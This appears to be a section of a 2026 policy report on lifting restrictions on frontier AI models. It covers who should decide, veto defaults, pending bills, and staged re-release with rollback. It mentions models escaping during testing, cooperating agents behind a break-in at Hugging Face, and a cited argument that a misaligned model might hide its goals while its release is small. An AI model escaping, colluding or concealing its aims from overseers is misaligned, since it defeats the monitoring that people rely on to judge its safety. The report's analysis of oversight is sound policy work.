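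The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work until it had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. In December 2017, more than three years later, it replaced the pause with a framework that required a panel to review each risky proposal before the government funded it. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the expected benefits justified the risks and that no safer method that worked equally well was available.

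The Asilomar and gain-of-function pauses each ended when scientists or officials had agreed on a procedure for deciding which experiments could go ahead, not because someone had proved the research safe. Agreement was easier at Asilomar because scientists could match precautions to each experiment and then learn from the results. Gain-of-function researchers sometimes create a more dangerous virus on purpose, and a better laboratory makes an accident less likely but does not make the virus less dangerous if it escapes. Similarly, protecting an AI model's weights better makes theft less likely but does not make the model less dangerous if it is stolen.

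The gradual loosening after Asilomar is closer to what Finke proposes for AI, but the scientists at Asilomar had much less money at stake than AI companies do. Withholding federal funding, as the US government did in 2014, would have little effect on those companies because they pay for their own training. The 2017 framework did not settle the argument about gain-of-function research, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until the government had written a stricter policy.

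## Who decides when restrictions lift

Someone has to judge whether a developer or government has met the conditions for lifting a restriction, and the judge's interests may affect the decision. In 2026 the company that wanted to resume usually made this judgment, though the Commerce Secretary made it for Fable 5. Under Finke's proposed treaty, every member government would have to agree.

### Seven possible deciders

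The table compares seven possible deciders, assuming roughly the legal arrangements of the United States.

| Decider | What it can know | What it gains or loses by lifting | Who can overrule it | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives and board | Most about their own models, little about rivals or secret threats | Sales and a lead over rivals; others would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe | The board can overrule executives; a government can where it has the legal power | Nobody outside the company |
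| Embedded evaluators | One company's records, as far as it allows | Little directly, but objecting may cost them access | The company | Nobody, since they only advise |
| Industry standards body | What its members share | Members profit from release, though each may want rivals held back | The members who fund it; courts | Members, if its rules allow |
| Regulator | Test results, company filings, perhaps classified intelligence | Blame if harm follows, and little credit if none does | Courts, ministers, the legislature | The restricted company |
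| Head of government | Intelligence and advisers' summaries | Economic growth and a national lead, against blame for a disaster | Courts, the legislature | The company, through the courts |
| Legislature | Hearings, and what agencies and companies tell it | Much the same, spread over many members | A presidential veto, courts, a later legislature | Voters; a company, on constitutional grounds |
| International organisation | Inspectors' and governments' reports | Its staff lose their role; its members' interests differ | Members that hold vetoes or leave | Governments, rarely companies |

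The company knows the most about its model and also gains the most from lifting the restriction. Proposals for reform would either share the company's knowledge with someone who has less money at stake, or let someone voters can remove make the decision.

A company that objects to a restriction can often ask for a hearing or go to court, but someone who thinks an official has lifted a restriction too early usually has no such procedure.

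### Company control

Companies can decide quickly and with good information. Their engineers know what they repaired and can stop a run within the hour if an alert is real. A regulator would have to learn the same facts from the people it was checking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated trade-offs. He still wants binding rules because he thinks the dangers are now clear enough to test for.

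In November, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz could not find an explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this in time.

The main argument against letting companies decide is that they have a financial incentive to keep going. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from shortly before Anthropic's share offering, cites reports that the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and could not cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the fixed part is about $41 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe whether or not it had a new model to sell. The article argues that such contracts, together with quarterly guidance to shareholders, discourage any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend.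 Anthropic did delay pretraining for six weeks despite these commitments, but a year-long pause would be much harder to reconcile with them.

A board can overrule the executives, but it usually sees only the evidence they choose to show it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, but the public cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong.

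### Embedded evaluators and licensed assessors

An embedded evaluator with access to the test logs could have checked OpenAI's claim in September that its agents had found no easy escape route. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House accord of 29 September called for similar steps industry-wide.

These commitments concern access, not authority. An evaluator who thinks a restart is premature can object, but the company's leadership still decides.

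The choice of evaluators is also contentious. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative blog, argues that the AI safety field grew up around Amodei and his associates, and that outside auditors would therefore have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. The post does not show that any evaluator has changed a finding for this reason. But the field is small, and a rival developer might reasonably refuse to let such an evaluator decide when the developer could release a model. Evaluators would be easier to trust if they disclosed their funding and a public body assigned them.

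Mowshowitz worries that a company can satisfy an auditor without being candid. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he regards as the real one. An auditor who checked only the legal document could approve a restart that the company's own policy would not allow.

Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". Each of the largest developers would have to hire one as an outside assessor and show it unredacted records. The assessor would report at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could suspend the model or restore it.

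The developer would hire its own assessor, so an assessor that found too many faults might lose a client. An assessor that wrongly cleared a model would be immune from most lawsuits over a resulting catastrophe, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. To counter these incentives, the bill requires a signed statement that the assessor has no conflict of interest. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether assessors are independent of the industry.

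The bill would also ask private firms, as assessors, to make political as well as technical judgements. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they would assess whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but deciding how much medical progress would justify that chance is a political choice.

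There may be too few qualified assessors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by a commentator who writes as amuse, compares such a shortage to one in a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. The bill would reduce this problem by requiring ongoing assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But those companies are the most likely to be under a restriction, so a backlog could still keep a repaired model off the market.

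### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, has been working on a public-private partnership that would set safety standards for frontier AI. It could compare results from several companies, which an evaluator inside one company cannot do. American nuclear operators set up a similar body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but it works alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant.

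Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, opposes leaving oversight to the industry. In an article for Project Syndicate, she argues that plans like Hassabis's would give AI companies too much influence over how the body is run, funded and organised. In her view, companies that profit from selling AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks, nor should they decide how much risk society accepts. Better technical staff might address the first objection but not the second.

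Ramos also thinks that people would trust a slowdown more if a government had called for it, because they would not suspect the companies of acting in their own interest. The same applies to the end of a pause. If an industry body announced that its members could resume work, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the decision was based on a safety finding or a commercial agreement. A publicly funded independent body could be more convincing, but Ramos acknowledges that governments would first have to invest heavily in expertise.

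### Regulators

Amodei wants AI to be regulated like aircraft. In his proposal, a government agency or licensed private testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. He would limit this power to risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that worsens the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

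A regulator can know some things that a company cannot. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. This matters in deciding when to lift a restriction, because a model that seems safe in a company's tests may still be risky if a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal it.

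Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. Le Pogam also fears that if only large companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies would be able to write them and keep competitors out.

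Amodei's proposed limits would partly address this, because an official confined to four kinds of risk could not openly block a model for its political opinions. But a cautious official could still delay it for years, since the public notices a disaster more readily than a benefit that never arrived. Amodei makes a similar complaint about medicine in the same essay, writing that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A regulator would need deadlines and a duty to give reasons, or companies could wait just as long for permission to resume.

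### Elected officials

Elected officials can claim a legitimacy that companies and experts lack. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, compared AI executives to a Latin-speaking priesthood that keeps everyone else in the dark. On this view, the people who would live with the consequences of AI should decide, through their representatives, how much risk to take. They seem to want more control than they have. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

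Elected officials may still misjudge the technical evidence. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen cited models that had escaped during testing and demanded that OpenAI immediately withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety. But the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was never on sale, so withdrawing Astra would not have removed it.

A head of government can act faster than a legislature, but the decision then depends on one person's view of the danger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that when Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in September, President Trump described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". A president with that view would have little reason to keep a restriction meant to prevent such an outcome, while a successor who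 took the danger more seriously might keep it for years on the same evidence.

Officials can also have financial interests of their own. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have the power to suspend and restore models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train frontier models, so anyone with a stake in the company has a reason to want training to continue.

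A legislature is harder for one person to capture, but it is slow. The House had only one week in September to act on AI before it left for the midterm elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached a full House vote by mid-September. A restriction that only Congress could lift might outlast its purpose by years, and one that Congress had to renew might lapse because nobody found time for a vote.

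### Why the default matters

Finke's agreement would end unless its members renewed it, while the draft treaty would stay in force until its parties agreed to relax it. When several parties hold a veto, this choice of default can affect the outcome more than the evidence does.

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union agree to cap training compute for two years, and each has a veto. When the two years end, the United States wants to lift the cap, but China and the EU want to keep it.

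If the cap expires unless all three governments renew it, the United States ends it by vetoing renewal. If the cap stays until all three agree to lift it, China or the EU keeps it in place by vetoing the change. The outcomes are opposite even though the three governments hold the same views in both cases.

| Parties that want to lift the cap | If it ends unless all three renew | If it stays unless all three end it |
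|---|---|---|
| None | Stays | Stays |
| One | Ends | Stays |
| Two | Ends | Stays |
| All three | Ends | Ends |

The two rules give the same result only when everyone agrees. If each party independently has a probability p of wanting to lift the cap, the cap survives with probability

(1 − p)³ when it needs renewal, and 1 − p³ when it does not.

If three governments must all agree to lift restrictions, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that the restrictions lift is 12.5%. If the restrictions instead expire unless all three agree to renew them, with the same odds, that chance is 87.5%. With ten governments, the figures are about 0.1% and 99.9%. Real governments influence one another, so their choices would not be independent, but every extra veto still makes the default harder to change.

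The United Nations Security Council has imposed sanctions both with and without an end date. Its sanctions on Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait had no end date, so lifting them required a new decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Some permanent members wanted to ease the sanctions in the late 1990s, but the United States and Britain did not, and the main economic sanctions lasted until 2003. The arms embargo that the Council imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000 was limited to 12 months, and it ended in May 2001 because the Council did not renew it.

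Which default is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the danger remains, L the harm from lifting too early if it does, and D the cost of keeping the restriction if the danger has passed. Keeping the restriction is better when

q × L > (1 − q) × D.

If lifting a restriction too early would do nine times as much harm as waiting too long, the restriction should stay whenever the probability that the danger remains is above 10%. That favours a restriction with no end date. Someone who fears officials more than AI would put a higher value on the harm from waiting too long, because it includes the harm from officials holding a power that nobody can take away. If the two harms are equal, the restriction should stay only if the danger is more likely than not to remain.

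Negotiators could also choose a voting rule between the two. If any two of the three parties could renew the cap, the United States could not end it alone, but two parties together could. But the United States and China would each have to accept that the other two parties could outvote it on a matter of national security.

### Powers in law and in draft

Most of the powers that governments have or want over frontier models include no rule for allowing a model back into use. The table shows the status of these powers at the start of December 2026.

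| Power | Status | What it can restrict | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | In force since August 2026 | Supply of general-purpose models in the EU | No expiry date or test for return; the Commission can close a case by accepting commitments |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Nothing; it asks for early access | Access lasts up to 30 days |
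| US export controls | In force | Supply of a model to foreigners | When the Commerce Department changes or withdraws its order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Use of models already on offer | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it | Development, internal use and release | After 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acts, or earlier if the order's criteria are met |
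| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | Nothing without the company's consent | No binding rule |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | California's in force; New York's from January 2027; Illinois's passed in 2026 | Mainly duties to disclose, report or undergo checks | No general procedure for restoring a model |

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first open a dialogue in which the developer offers safety measures. If the Commission finds the measures sufficient, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company could avoid a restriction this way, but the article has no similar procedure for returning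 a model to the market after it has been withdrawn or recalled.

The American executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) avoids the problem because its reviews are voluntary, as Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported. In early August the government met the leading AI companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how it regulated frontier models. Developers cannot prepare to meet rules they have not seen, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

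Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as a loss of control. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

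The bill sets no end date for a shutdown and no criteria for restoring the system. If a company needed three weeks to repair a fault, the deadline for asking the department to reconsider would already have passed. Officials could presumably withdraw their order, but the bill would not require them to. It does require the company to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown need not be permanent.

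Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened ten days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents outside structured testing. But the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension would end unless the Commerce Secretary renewed it. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days, so a suspension could last at most 135 days without renewal. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

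Each order would have to state the criteria for ending it. The Secretary would have to withdraw the order once the company met those criteria or the imminent risk had passed. If the company requested withdrawal, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The company could also ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

These are the most detailed rules for lifting a restriction in any of the American measures, but they would have less effect in a short suspension. Apart from a narrow exception, no court could review a preliminary order until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have ended before then. A court could set aside a final order only on limited grounds, for example if it was arbitrary. The Secretary alone decides on renewal, so the time limits require the Secretary to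 give new reasons but not to persuade an opponent, unlike those in the example with three vetoes.

Trahan's summary describes the bill's emergency procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Commerce Secretary might still use export controls for a different stated reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model. The summary lists no procedure for someone who believes the Secretary has lifted an order too early.

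The White House accord is weaker. Six companies signed it, and according to the Associated Press it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Common Dreams calls it voluntary and nonbinding. A signatory that paused under the accord could resume whenever its own board was satisfied, even if the external auditor objected.

California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation. An audit or a disclosure can reveal that a company broke its own safety policy before it resumed work, but it does not by itself stop the work. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding requirements for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules do. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum, in which case stricter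 state rules would stay in force if the federal government relaxed its own.

Neither House bill is close to becoming law. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies several areas of possible agreement between the parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

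Some lawmakers want a permanent ban, with no procedure for lifting it. After Amodei's November essay, Representative Greg Casar renewed his call to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to do so. A later Congress would have to repeal such a law before development could resume.

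### Countries that host no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models and no say in when those models return to use. In June, for example, foreign governments had no vote on which institutions regained access to Mythos 5. A cyberattack or an engineered virus could still reach these countries. They would also share in any medical or economic benefits, but they depend on foreign companies and governments for access to the models.

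A country without a developer can still restrict a model in its own territory, as Italy did with ChatGPT, but it cannot make a company offer a model there or prevent a release elsewhere. A few countries have more influence because they supply something developers need. The Netherlands, for example, could slow the whole industry by restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

Ramos thinks that the US government should show the will to protect the world's population as well as its own, and that many other countries need public institutions to oversee AI. Such an institution could test a model before it returned to the national market and publish the results. But an American president answers only to American voters, so a foreign government's findings would influence the president mainly if they also worried Americans or affected sales.

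A treaty could give these countries a formal vote. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide by majority vote after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Most members had no nuclear weapons, but their votes counted as much as those of the countries that did. Finke's agreement between China and NATO would leave out India, Brazil and all of Africa.

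Giving every country a veto would make any default almost impossible to change. A majority vote would avoid this, but the United States and China might not join an agreement that let countries without frontier AI decide when those two may build it. A pause is safer if no one outside it builds a large data centre, so a government without frontier AI could promise not to host one and ask in return for a vote on when the pause ends.

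## Bringing held-back systems into use

After a restriction is lifted, the developer still has to decide who gets the system first and how quickly everyone else follows. A careful developer tests the exact version that people will use, opens it to vetted users, widens access in stages, watches for faults, and keeps a way to withdraw the system. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through some of these steps in the summer of 2026. Other industries, especially aviation, have much more practice at returning systems to use.

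### Testing the version that people will use

A model's weights determine only part of its behaviour. The rest depends on the instructions the developer adds to every conversation, the tools the model can use and the safety classifiers around it. Developers also often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which can slightly change its answers. Test results from before a pause are good evidence of the model's behaviour afterwards only if none of this has changed. Fable 5, for example, returned to use with a new classifier, so a thorough tester would check that the classifier was running on every service that offered the model.

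The test should include harmless requests, because a developer could otherwise pass it by blocking nearly everything. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Roughly 99% of blocked requests would be harmless, even though the classifier seems accurate.

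Attackers also keep developing new techniques while a model is off the market. A retest therefore needs to use the newest ones, even if the developer has changed nothing.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing shows what a developer can gain by starting with users it has checked. Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April 2026 because it feared that its Mythos model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year (Nolan, 2026). Defenders would use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

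Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software weaknesses of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 weaknesses in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. This suggests that the newer model is better at finding weaknesses, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

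Repairing the weaknesses took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 weaknesses as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real, though they agreed with the severity rating in only 62% of cases. Someone then had to report each weakness to the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had to write and distribute a repair. Anthropic had reported 530 serious weaknesses to maintainers, who had repaired 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 repairs from 1,596 reports across all severities, or about 6%.

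Part of the explanation is that finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a weakness, and many of these reports were only weeks old. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies that repair their own code have an easier time. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to repair more than 2,100 weaknesses.

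Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the programme a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding weaknesses, and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its totals without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired weaknesses, since attackers could use them, but outsiders therefore cannot check most of the count. There is some outside evidence against Schneier's claim about the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

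### Who was left out

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme once they had met its security requirements. Several came from power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the programme reached about one in a thousand of them at most.

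An organisation outside the programme benefits when a partner repairs software that both of them use, such as a browser, but nobody scans the programs it wrote for itself. A repair can also put the organisation at risk until it updates, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the weakness, and attack anyone still using the old one. More repairs also mean more patches to install, and Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff to install every patch.

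In April, several large American banks already had access to Anthropic's Mythos, but senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution that did, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access, both for fair competition and to prevent misuse (CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*).

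Others in Europe preferred to wait. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, supported limiting access for now. The Swiss financial regulator warned that giving wide access to the model immediately could endanger the whole financial system, according to Clubic's *Les USA veulent garder la main sur Claude Mythos face aux banques*. Clubic also reported that the White House was blocking about 70 more organisations from joining the access list while the National Security Agency was already using Mythos. The list began as the company's own choice of partners, but on 4 May the eurozone's finance ministers discussed it.

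A developer can reduce this unfairness without giving everyone the model. It can publish its criteria for admission, and it can scan other organisations' software on their behalf, as Anthropic did for open-source projects. Doing the scanning itself would also limit leaks like the one on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, which vetting does not fully prevent.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before launch. Access to a model of this class went from about 200 organisations to anyone with an account, with no announced stage in between.

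### A staged release in numbers

A staged release fills that gap by opening access in steps, each of which depends on what the previous step showed. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, and a returning model has a serious fault that occurs at random in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. The developer sends 1% of sessions to the model, chosen at random. The model then handles 100,000 sessions a day and produces one fault a day on average. The chance of at least one fault on the first day is

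1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

A fault that would occur about 100 times a day in a full release has about a 95% chance of occurring at least once in the first three days of a 1% release. If the developer needs six hours to notice the problem and withdraw the model, a full release would produce about 25 faults in that time, while a 1% release would probably produce none.

The table shows how long a 1% release must last to have a 95% chance of producing at least one fault.

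| How often the fault occurs | Average faults a day at 1% | Time needed at 1% | Average faults a day at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 100 | About 45 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 300 days | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 | 82 years | 0.01 |

These times assume that the developer notices every fault. If its monitors catch only one fault in ten, a three-day wait becomes 30 days. Like any clean test record, three days without a fault would not prove the model safe for full release, so a developer would normally expand the release in stages, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, and wait at each.

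The developer should decide in advance what will make it stop the release, because if it waits to see the numbers, it will be tempted to choose a limit that lets it continue. Suppose it will accept an average of one fault a day during the 1% stage and will withdraw the model after five in one day. If the true average is one, five or more faults will occur by chance on only about 0.4% of days. If the true average is ten, the rule has about a 97% chance of stopping the release on the first day.

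### What a small release cannot find

One limit, shown in the table, is that rare faults appear only when many people are using the model. Another is that some common faults take a long time to show. A model might write a program with a security weakness that nobody exploits until eight months later, long after the release has reached everyone. Waiting a few more days at 1% would not help. The developer can at least record which version of the model did which work, so that customers can find and check the affected programs.

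Other faults arise from how people use a model. A random 1% of sessions will contain few determined attackers, and a group of vetted security teams may contain none. Once the model is available to everyone, one person can publish a way around its safeguards, and the failure rate then jumps. The calculation assumes that sessions fail independently, which is wrong here and may also be wrong for agents that work together. A trial with a handful of agents might never have produced the cooperation behind the attack on Hugging Face.

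Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is most concerned about faults that a model hides. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that a capable model with the wrong goals might recognise this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Such a model would behave well in a small release because the release was small, so the number of clean sessions would be almost no evidence of what it would do with more access.

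In a staged release, developers also learn from harm that has already happened. That is acceptable when the harm is a broken spreadsheet, but if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, even one failure is too many. Tests and safeguards have to address such dangers before the first stage begins.

### Keeping a way back

To withdraw a model quickly, a developer needs a replacement. Anthropic could send blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 because the older model was still running. If a developer has already given the old model's chips to the new one, it may not have the capacity to move customers back. In a 1% release, the developer has to move only 100,000 sessions a day, which is another reason to start small.

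Someone also needs the authority to withdraw a model without calling a meeting. For models that a company uses internally, the AI Futures Project suggests putting a named person in charge of responding to signs of misalignment, with the power to withdraw any model they judge too risky. A public release needs the same arrangement, because a fault may appear at night, when the executives who approved the launch may be unavailable.

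Withdrawing a model stops new sessions but does not undo old ones. The messages it sent and the code it wrote remain.

### What customers have to prepare for

A company's software usually names the model it wants in each request it sends. If the developer withdraws that model, the requests fail until someone changes the name or the software switches to another model. Fable 5's customers lost access to it in a single evening, so anyone without a replacement had to find one while their product was down.

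Automatically switching to another model keeps a product running, but the substitute may format its answers differently, refuse different requests or make different mistakes. A program that reads a price from a fixed place in the answer might stop working, or it might read the wrong number and keep running. Customers should test the substitute before they need it and record which model answered each request.

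A weaker model can also take over in the middle of a job, whenever Fable 5's classifiers block a request. If a job takes 20 steps and the classifiers have a 1% chance of blocking each one, there is an 18% chance that the weaker model will do at least one of them. A person at a keyboard would see the notice of the switch, but it may go unread if the job runs overnight.

A model can return under the same name but behave differently, as Fable 5 did with some coding tasks. A sensible customer keeps a set of its own past tasks with known good answers, runs them again when the model comes back, and moves its work over gradually.

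Access rules can create more work for the employer than for the developer. Under the June order, an employee's citizenship determined whether they could use Fable 5, but many companies do not record citizenship in the systems that control access to software. Anti-discrimination law also limits how American employers may restrict staff by citizenship. They have to check contractors and automated tools as well as permanent staff.

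Contracts give customers limited protection. Many excuse a supplier that cannot deliver because of a government order, but the customer may still owe its own clients a working service. A customer can negotiate notice periods, refunds for prepaid usage and how long older models stay available. It can also ask the supplier to report changes to safety filters, which may affect the customer's work as much as a new model would. A tested substitute is worth more, because a refund will not keep a hospital's software running.

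The more customers depend on a model, the more harm withdrawing it does. This gives the developer another reason to find serious faults before it has to choose between leaving a faulty system on sale and cutting off people who need it.

### When several generations arrive together

The models that returned to use in 2026 had been unavailable for weeks or months, and customers had used similar ones in the meantime. After a pause of several years, the change could be much larger, because developers might have several finished generations ready or might use the overhang to produce them in quick succession.

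A developer could release the waiting models one at a time, oldest first. Suppose there are three, and each spends a month with vetted users and two months in a staged release. The third would reach everyone nine months after the pause ended. Users would face a smaller change each time, and a fault in one model might show up before a stronger model arrived. Time in service also lets a developer find and fix errors. Windows on Theory gives the example of TeX, a typesetting program to which its creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990. Since then he has only corrected errors, and the program is now nearly free of them.

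The oldest model is not necessarily the safest to release first. If researchers learned a lot about alignment during the pause, the newest model might be more capable and better behaved. Releasing older models first would then expose people to faults the developer had already fixed, and would use chips to run models that few customers wanted. The developer could instead start with the newest model, strictly limiting its tools and how long it may work unattended, and loosen those limits in stages.

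Neither method works if competitors ignore it. A company that takes nine months to release three models will lose customers to one that releases its best on the first day, so spacing out the generations would probably need a common rule. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, and the new models are open to the whole world. The ceiling cannot rise too slowly, because agreements weaken over time. The post cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and concludes that the two countries should get what they want from their agreement within a decade or two.

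### How slowly organisations absorb AI

Most organisations could not use several new generations of AI at once. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms that used AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later, although capable chatbots had been on sale throughout. Newer figures are higher, partly because the bureau has broadened its question. A firm may also count as using AI even if only one employee drafts letters with it.

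Older technologies took even longer. The economist Paul David found that electric motors supplied about half the mechanical power in American factories only around 1920, almost 40 years after the first central power stations opened. Owners gained more from redesigning the factory around the motors than from just replacing a steam engine with a motor. In one AI scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, firms similarly need years to fit AI into complex work because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff.

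Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at today's level, it would change society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. If so, a pause of a year or two on new models would delay fewer benefits than it seems, since most firms would still be learning to use the existing ones. The delay would mainly affect those who adopt new models fastest, such as research laboratories and software companies.

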